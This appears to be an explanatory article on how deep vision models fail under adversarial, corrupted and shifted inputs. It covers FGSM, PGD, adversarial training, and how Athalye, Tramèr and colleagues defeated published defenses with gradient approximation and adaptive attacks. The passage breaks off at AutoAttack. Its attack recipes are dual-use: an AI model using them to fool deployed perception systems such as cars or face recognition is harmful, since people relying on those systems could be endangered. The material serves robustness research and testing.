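# The fragility of deep vision models under adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, and how it is tested before deployment

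## Image classifiers, depth networks and the ways their inputs can change

A deep vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a description of it, such as the name of the main object or the distance to everything in view. Phones use these models to recognise faces, and some cars and robots use them to navigate. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a model's robustness as its capacity to keep its predictive performance stable when the input data vary. The paper adds that robustness is hard to assess without specifying which variations count and how much loss of performance is tolerable. For example, a model may work well in dim light but fail in fog. In a car or robot, the network is one part of a perception system, which combines sensors, networks, tracking and memory to give the machine an account of its surroundings. An error in the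 network therefore does not always lead to an error by the machine.

Suppose a camera behind the windscreen of a car takes a photograph on a dry afternoon. A stop sign stands on the right, with a white line across the road beneath it. A van is stopped 10 metres ahead, and a house stands at the end of the street, 40 metres away. A computer stores the photograph as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

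An image classifier turns this list into one score for each class in a fixed set that its designers chose, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A monocular depth network estimates distance from a single image, without a second camera or a laser to measure range. It takes the same list and returns a depth map, which holds one distance for every pixel. In *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) define this as the distance from the camera to the scene along the pixel's line of sight.

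Both networks consist of the same simple parts. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The neurons of one layer feed those of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training finds good values for them using images with known answers. For a classifier, people usually supply the labels. For a depth network, the distances come from a depth camera, a simulator or a laser scanner. A laser scanner may measure the distance for only a few of the pixels, about 5 percent in KITTI, a well-known set of driving scenes.

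A loss function then turns each answer into a penalty. For classifiers the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which is 0.69 if "stop sign" gets a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it gets 0.9. For depth, the average gap in metres between predicted and true distance will do. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the average loss over m training images as

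R̂(w) = (1/m) · Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where w stands for the parameters, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of this average, that is, how fast it would rise or fall with each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats, usually on a fresh handful of images each time. Nothing in the procedure specifies which features of a stop sign the network should use. Any pattern that lowers the loss will serve. Backpropagation can also hold the parameters still and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and many attacks start from that calculation.

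### What a test score promises

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will classify new images correctly, because a network with more parameters than training images may have memorised those images. Developers therefore set some images aside before training and measure the share that the trained classifier labels correctly. Researchers call this share clean accuracy when the images are unaltered.

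The case for trusting held-out accuracy rests on the assumption that every pair of image and right answer, whether in the training set, the test set or later use, is drawn independently from a single fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such pairs independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If the assumption holds, held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on all future images, and a standard inequality that Petersen and Zech use gives the margin of error. For one classifier, fixed before the test, the gap between measured and true accuracy exceeds √( ln(2/q) / 2m ) with probability at most q, where m is the number of test images. With m = 10,000 and q = 0.05, the margin is 0.014, so a measured accuracy of 95 percent means a true accuracy between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent. The margin doesn't depend on the distribution or on how the network works inside.

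That strong result helps to explain why people took a high score on held-out images from the same source as a sign of competence. Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most researchers also had no interest in specially made images, because until about 2013 classifiers usually made mistakes even on ordinary test images. In late 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to images could make good classifiers fail.

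The guarantee covers only the average error over one distribution. Petersen and Zech illustrate this limit with a coffee drinker who keeps a table of ratings and never buys coffee for less than one euro. A model trained on the table has no basis for judging coffee below that price, yet its expected error stays low because the drinker will keep avoiding it. Similarly, if a camera car has never driven in snow, its test set contains no snow either, so the network's mistakes in snow would not lower its measured accuracy until the first winter.

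Independence is also doubtful, as Petersen and Zech note about practice in general. Ten thousand frames from a few dozen drives contain many near copies, so the margin of 1.4 points is too narrow. Attackers deliberately violate the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. Goodfellow points out that they can change the distribution by choosing unusual inputs, and can make the draws dependent by finding one input the model gets wrong and sending it repeatedly. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore treat success on same-distribution data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

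### Four changes to one photograph

The street photograph can depart from the training conditions in several ways, which call for different tests.

| Change | Example on the street photograph | Who or what picks it | Limit on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small worst-case change | A faint speckle that turns "stop sign" into another label | An attacker or tester, to suit this image and this model | A fixed numerical budget |
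| Common corruption | Fog, blur, noise or compression over the same picture | Weather, equipment or a script, with no regard to the model | Preset severity levels in tests, none in nature |
| Natural distribution shift | A new picture of such a street, in snow or from another camera | Time, place and equipment | None |
| Reversal of a spurious correlation | The stop sign without its white line, or another sign with one | A change in the world, or a tester who rearranges the cues | None; the sign itself stays as it was |

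The speckled picture is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, to make a model give a wrong output. Usage varies, and Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers to include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it didn't begin as a clean image. A claim about adversarial examples means little without a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and must work from the model's outputs, or design images to fool a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" for quite different amounts of access.

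*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes corruption robustness, the probability of a right answer averaged over common corruptions, from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change tailored to the classifier. A classifier that errs on one speckle in a million is nearly perfect on average but still fails in the worst case. The paper's image set has 75 corruptions, with five severities for each type. A corruption such as fog can change a pixel's value much more than an adversarial speckle is allowed to, and still leave a sign readable to a person.

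A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later, so a corruption can count as one. In a natural shift, the new pictures are real photographs, not edited copies of old ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model trained on traffic signs photographed where it rarely snows and then used in heavy snow. Such a change can't be measured pixel by pixel, and *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) notes that the cause of a shift is often not obvious. Makers of driving systems specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which a system is meant to work, but shifts also occur inside it. Artificial noise is a poor substitute for natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against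 synthetic changes brought little or no consistent gain on real ones.

Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from give-way signs, and in the training pictures 95 percent of the stop signs have a white line beneath them and 95 percent of the give-way signs do not. The correlation between line and label is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces spurious correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear against water, and others come from how the data was collected, as when one class of picture happens to carry a photographer's signature. A spurious correlation does harm only if the model relies on it. The resulting decision rule is called a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*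 (2020) as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions.

On 1,000 test pictures with the same proportions, half of them stop signs, a classifier that relies only on the line gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95 percent. It misclassifies all 25 stop signs without a line and all 25 give-way signs with one, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. If a road authority repainted the junctions so that the proportions reversed, overall accuracy would drop to 5 percent, though no sign had changed. The overall score on a test set from the same distribution cannot reveal this reliance on the line, because the shortcut is useful there too.

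### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

To speak of the worst small change, one needs a measure of "small". Write δ for the list of amounts added to the pixel values of image x. Two norms are in common use:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The L-infinity norm limits the change to each value separately, while the L2 norm limits the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that the attack may reach. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A red pixel on the stop sign with values (180, 30, 40) may become (188, 22, 48) but not (189, 30, 40). All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change at once,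 giving an L2 size of up to 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 would allow a change of only 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spread it evenly, or half the full range if it all went into a single value.

The budget is meant to keep the correct label the same, so that nobody has to relabel each altered image. Goodfellow uses handwritten digits to show why the choice of norm matters. In a comparison that left out the 1s, the L2 distance between a 4 and a 9 was only 2.83, while the distance between a 4 and a noisy copy of it was 4.8, so L2 ranked the noisy copy as the bigger change. L-infinity ranked them correctly, with the noisy copy at 0.3 and the nearest digit of another class at 0.76. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly, and that results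 on tiny images carry over badly to larger ones. These are reasons not to treat the benchmark score as a forecast of security in practice, and Goodfellow would not treat it that way either. He calls these norm-bounded contests a toy game, valuable for basic research because the rules are clear and the defender keeps losing.

Let Δ be the set of all changes within the budget. Over n test images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

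where f gives the classifier's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Since Δ includes the option of changing nothing, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on every allowed change to each image. Even in whole steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or about 10 to the power 3,780 versions of one small picture. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even for networks with a single layer. Testers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that picture, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might succeed. The share of images that the classifier still gets right under every attack tried is therefore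 an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with a clean accuracy of 94.78 percent and a robust accuracy of 0 percent at 8/255. That zero is exact, because the true value cannot be lower, whereas a result of 60 percent would show only that the true value is 60 percent or less. Lower bounds require mathematical proof, and Croce and colleagues say that these bounds are often far below the real figure. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked versions of its training images.

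### Errors in depth

Monocular depth estimation is difficult even with unaltered images, because a single picture cannot determine the scale of a scene. A model of a street at one-twentieth of its size, photographed from one-twentieth of the distance, would give the same picture as the real street. Networks therefore infer scale from regularities in their training data, such as the usual size of a van. Liu and colleagues distinguish metric depth, in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which leaves the scale unknown and sometimes a constant shift as well. When both are unknown, if D is a correct relative depth map, then so is αD + β for any positive α and any β.

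Depth networks are commonly scored by absolute relative error (AbsRel), which divides the size of the error at each pixel by the true depth and averages the results over all pixels. For example, if a network predicts 12 metres for a pixel on a van 10 metres away and 36 metres for a pixel on a house 40 metres away, the relative errors are 2/10 and 4/40, and AbsRel over the two pixels is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15.

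If the network instead predicts 5 and 20 metres, AbsRel is 0.5, and a car that trusted the output would place the van at half its true distance. Many evaluations, however, first fit the scale and shift that bring the prediction closest to the true depths. Here, doubling both numbers makes the prediction perfect, so the score becomes 0. In their comparison, Liu and colleagues apply such a fit even to models that predict metres, to judge the shape of the scene separately from its scale, and it is fair for that purpose. But the fit uses the true distances, which a car on the road does not have unless another sensor measures some of them. A low error after the fit is therefore not evidence that the predicted distances in metres are right.

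AbsRel is also an average, so, like average accuracy, it can hide serious errors in a small share of cases. If a pedestrian 10 metres away fills 1 percent of the pixels and the network predicts 40 metres for those pixels but is exact everywhere else, AbsRel is only 0.03.

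## The first laboratory demonstrations, 2013 to 2015

### Spam and malware filters

Attacks on classifiers are older than attacks on deep vision networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters, which add up a weight for each word in an email. Lowd and Meek did the same soon afterwards. A spammer could fool such a filter and keep the message readable by misspelling the words that counted most heavily against it or adding words common in legitimate mail.

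In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked linear and nonlinear detectors of malicious PDF files. Some researchers had expected nonlinear classifiers to be harder to evade. The detectors worked from counts of about 100 keywords in each file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy but removing them can corrupt it, so the attack could only raise the counts, and it used the gradient of the detector's score to choose which counts to raise. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled. Neural networks seemed harder to evade at first, but only because their gradients were close to zero and the search stalled. A version of the attack that also made each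 file more like known harmless ones evaded them far more often.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at a similar method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to find out what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch its predicted class, expecting the object or its background to change visibly.

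For an image x with values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l chosen in advance, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they instead minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l). The second term is the usual training loss, calculated as if l were the correct label, and c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They searched for a value of c that kept the change small but still produced the label l. The method needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it is a white-box attack.

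"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) tested three groups of models for adversarial examples. The first group was trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It included linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The second was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The third was QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube. The researchers added a car detector to it. In every network, they found an adversarial example very close to each image they tried.

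The best-known examples involve AlexNet. The paper shows photographs that the network classified correctly, each beside a copy that looks the same but that the network labelled "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They say they picked the examples at random.

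On MNIST, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. The search for adversarial changes was designed to make every image fail, so the 0 percent was unsurprising. The important findings were how little distortion this took and that testing with random noise would not have revealed the weakness.

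Penalising large weights during training made classifiers somewhat harder to fool but less accurate. The strongest penalty raised the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error on unaltered test digits from 7.4 to 20 percent.

### Transfer to other networks

To test whether adversarial examples exploited quirks of individual networks, Szegedy and colleagues fed the examples made for each MNIST model to all the others. A network with 100 units in each hidden layer misclassified 20.3 percent of the examples made for one with 200, though it made no errors on the same images unaltered or with random noise of 0.1. Other pairs showed much less transfer, and a few of the higher error rates mean little. The most heavily penalised linear classifier, for instance, misclassified 22.7 percent of another model's adversarial examples but also 21.2 percent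 of the unaltered images.

In their second experiment, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, then altered test digits to fool the first network. The table gives the error rates of the other two networks on those digits.

| Change to the test digits | Network trained on the same half, different layer sizes | Network trained on the other half, same layer sizes |
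|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools the first network (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The right-hand column is evidence against plain overfitting, the idea that a network makes errors because it has fitted chance features of its particular training images. Two networks with no training images in common would have fitted different chance features, yet an enlarged change made for one raised the other's error from about 2 to 43 percent. Overfitting may still contribute, since the effect was much stronger between networks that shared their training data. The experiment also cannot rule out a weakness that comes from MNIST as a whole, because both networks were trained on halves of it.

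Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets that are too improbable to appear in a test set but are densely spread, like the rational numbers among the reals, so almost every image has one nearby. This does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because there is no obvious reason for separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

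### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum w·x, and let an attacker change each of the n input values by at most ε. The new sum is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

To raise it as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the sum rises by

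ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = ε·m·n

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights and m is their average. Reversing the signs lowers the sum by the same amount.

Suppose m is 0.01, ε is a single step of 1/255, and the sum starts at 2, which a logistic classifier converts to a probability of 88 percent. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker can lower the sum by 0.12, lowering the probability to 87 percent. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the attacker can lower the sum by 5.9, and the probability falls to 2 percent. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions would cancel, and the sum for the larger image would typically shift by only about 0.015. This is why random noise had little effect in the MNIST experiment.

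Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. If so, an attacker can treat the loss J as a straight slope around the image and take the whole step at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one pass of backpropagation per image, whereas the earlier search solved an optimisation problem for each one.

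With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised a linear classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 percent of images at ε = 0.1. Those images had been preprocessed, so that ε is not comparable with values on the usual 0 to 1 scale. Some of the changes were visible, since a budget of 0.25 lets each pixel shift by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. The paper's justification for this budget is that people can still read the digits. It illustrates an imperceptible change with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, relabelled at ε = 0.007.

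This step is crude but worked often, which is good evidence that these networks are close to linear near ordinary images. It is still a weak attack, and later versions that repeat the step many times proved stronger. In the paper's most hopeful result, training on attacked digits cut the maxout network's error from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but that figure covers only the one-step attack. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86.2 percent.

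The linear account also offers an explanation for transfer. A change need only point in roughly the right direction, so it should fool any classifier with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial digits made for the maxout network to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The corresponding figure was 54.3 percent for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. Combining networks gave little protection. When the attack targeted just one of twelve networks, the combined classifier still had an error rate of 87.9 percent.

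### Linear models without the weakness

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts for growth in the shift but not in w·x, the sum being shifted. If weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, w·x grows in proportion too. In the example above, the sum for the large image would then start at 98, not 2, and lowering it by 5.9 would not change the answer. They tested this on linear classifiers that distinguished 3s from 7s, at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Causing the classifiers to mislabel 99 percent of the digits took about the same change per pixel at both sizes, and a person could see the change in both cases.

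Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise, so the most efficient way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which also changes the correct answer. But when they replaced 5 percent of the images with pure noise and let the classifier fit every training image exactly, barely perceptible changes fooled it. Both classifiers were linear, so linearity alone cannot be the cause. They blamed overfitting and suspected the same of deep networks, though overfitting does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks.

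The argument from size is partly correct. Designers normally start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, to keep its sums in the same range. An image with 49 times as many values gets weights about 7 times smaller, so the attacker's shift grows sevenfold, from 0.12 to about 0.84, while the sum stays roughly the same. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved that the vulnerability of common networks before training rises with the square root of the number of inputs. They then observed the same effect in trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side, although strong adversarial training could remove it.

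Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so for *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large photographs instead. They trained 192 networks at four image sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, with and without defences, and found that larger images generally needed less distortion to fool the network. For one network that classified photographs of seeds after JPEG compression, the root-mean-square change sufficient to fool it on 90 percent of the images fell from about 1.4 steps out of 255 to 0.7 as image size increased. They leave open whether the geometry of large inputs, the data or the network design is responsible. Researchers have since proposed other explanations, some with proofs.

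### Confident labels for meaningless images

Earlier attacks on vision models had all started from a recognisable picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked whether networks would also confidently label images that showed nothing recognisable. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the one the network scores highest for each class. One version changed individual pixels and produced images like television static, while the other changed a formula that draws regular patterns.

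On MNIST, both versions soon produced unrecognisable images that the LeNet network labelled as particular digits with 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, though 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99 percent. The median for patterns was 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations. Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, without forming the object. The probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so a distinctive feature may be enough to give one class most of the total.

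Nguyen and colleagues then added a class for fooling images and retrained their networks. The median confidence that new fooling images could reach dropped from 88.1 to 11.7 percent for ImageNet, but fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference for MNIST.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that, at least for small images, fooling images could be found without a search. They gave a maxout network 10,000 samples of random noise, and it assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 98.35 percent of cases. A linear classifier did so for 59.8 percent and a radial basis function network for none. This fits the linear account, in which scores become more extreme far from the training data. High confidence therefore didn't show that an input was a real picture of anything, and retraining on one family of fooling images wasn't a general remedy.

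### Attackers, cameras and real use

In the vision experiments, the researchers fed the altered pixel values directly to the network. They did not test whether a change of two steps per pixel would survive printing, being photographed from an angle or compression by a camera. The results also left open how much an attacker could do without access to the target network. The gradient attacks used the target's parameters, and the evolutionary search used its confidence scores over thousands of generations. Some altered images also fooled networks they were not made for, which suggested that an attacker might need less access, but in these tests the substitute and target networks were trained on the same collection of images.

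Searching for the smallest change that causes an error also does not reflect how an attacker would behave. Biggio and Roli point out that this search measures a model's sensitivity, whereas an attacker would use all the change available to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. For security assessments, they recommend plotting accuracy as the permitted change grows. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) adds that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real one. Spammers and malware writers had an obvious motive and were already evading filters. For vision, Nguyen and colleagues could only imagine someone deceiving a face-recognition camera or a driverless car. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they did not know how often adversarial inputs would appear without anyone searching for them.

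## How attack testing became reliable and what robust models achieve now

Goodfellow and colleagues reported a 17.9 percent error after training a network on attacked digits, but they measured it with a one-step attack. A better attack might have fooled the network far more often. Many later defenses were also tested with weak attacks. Reported robust accuracy meant little until researchers could tell whether a network was robust or the attack was weak.

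### Projected gradient descent

The loss around an image is only roughly a straight slope, so a single large step along the gradient can miss the worst point within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

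x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. The attack increases the loss, but its name includes the word "descent" because this is treated as descent on the negative of the loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each colour value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, in steps of 2. A value of 180 can therefore move anywhere from 172 to 188. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 183. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 185, then to 187, then to 189, which the projection cuts to 188. Because all 3,072 values in the image change at once, the gradient for this value may then change sign, and the next step would lower it to 186. A tester can repeat the search from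 other random starting points and count the attack on that image as successful if any run fools the model.

Such a search could get stuck on a low peak of the loss. To check whether it did, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that higher, isolated peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The conjecture suited the networks they tested, whose gradients were informative, but other researchers soon published defenses with uninformative gradients.

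### Training against the attack

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues proposed to minimise the loss under the worst allowed change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels, and Δ is the set of changes within the budget. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change to an image that most damages the current network's performance. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for parameters for which even the most damaging change does little harm. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each image in a small batch, then updates the parameters by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

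This update treats δ as fixed, even though changing the parameters also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for common networks, so the theorem only motivates the method. The evidence that it works comes from experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

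Network size mattered a great deal in training against PGD. Small networks ended up giving the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. When the attack budget was large, networks trained on one-step attacks adapted to the narrow set of images those attacks produce and had no robustness to PGD. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 17.9 percent.

After adversarial training, the large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1 percent when the attack took one step, 50.0 percent with seven steps and 45.8 percent with twenty. When the attacker had to craft the images on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2 percent. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a smaller network classified 89.3 percent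 of digits correctly under an attack that took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory and published both networks so that others could attack them.

### Defenses that spoiled the gradient

PGD can miss a model's weaknesses when the gradient it follows is not useful. Biggio and colleagues had already seen neural networks resist evasion in 2013 merely because their gradients were close to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because an attacker could not use their gradients.

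Some of these defenses cleaned each image with a step that had no usable derivative. The output of such a step closely resembles its input, so Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally on the forward pass but treated its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defenses changed the image or the network at random, so each gradient pointed in a different direction. The attackers averaged the gradients over many random draws to recover a useful direction. A few defenses passed the image through a long loop of computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, the attackers wrote the image as x = h(z), chose h so that the loop would leave h(z) unchanged, and searched over z instead.

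These methods cut the accuracy of six defenses to between 0 and 9 percent, not counting the adversarial training that some of them added. The seventh defense, tested on MNIST, kept 55 percent accuracy. The network built by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the claims made about it.

They also listed signs of a failing attack that a tester can spot without understanding the defense. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attacker with the network's parameters should beat one without them. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should make the attack succeed more often, and allowing unlimited changes should make it succeed every time, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. If any of these is not true, the most likely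 explanation is a poor attack.

### Attacks fitted to each defense

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Under the checklist, researchers should state a threat model, report clean accuracy, plot the attack's success against its budget, and use several kinds of attack, including one designed for the defense in question. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), evidently added later, answers the checklist point by point, but its answers can miss the point. Its entry for "threat model" says that the defense has no detector and no denoiser, although a threat model should describe the attacker. Carlini and colleagues had warned against treating the list as a test to pass, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses did not satisfy them all.

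An attack designed for a particular defense is called adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defense papers used one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then defeated thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences using only well-known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate of all defenses. But they reported every defense they had chosen at the start, not just the ones they defeated.

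One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over a very small distance. The original paper reported 50.0 percent accuracy for a version with adversarial training, using attacks with 20 to 40 steps of PGD and adversarial images made on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without a trend. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image before each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16 percent. The defense had made adversarial training worse, because a network cannot learn to resist adversarial examples that the training attack fails to find.

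Another defense tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and rejecting it if the class scores shifted too much. It was reported to detect 71.4 percent of attacks. Ordinary PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally high score, which makes the altered images easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a real photograph from another class. The detector then caught 17 percent, and none once they also averaged over the noise, while the classifier was wrong every time. A third defense used random numbers while classifying and got even unaltered images wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

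No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that someone has to study each defense and build the attack by hand. This makes evaluation slow and dependent on the skill and motives of the evaluator, who is usually the person proposing the defense.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted an automatic test that would catch most bad evaluations without any tuning, though they accepted that no such test could be final. They began by fixing two faults in PGD.

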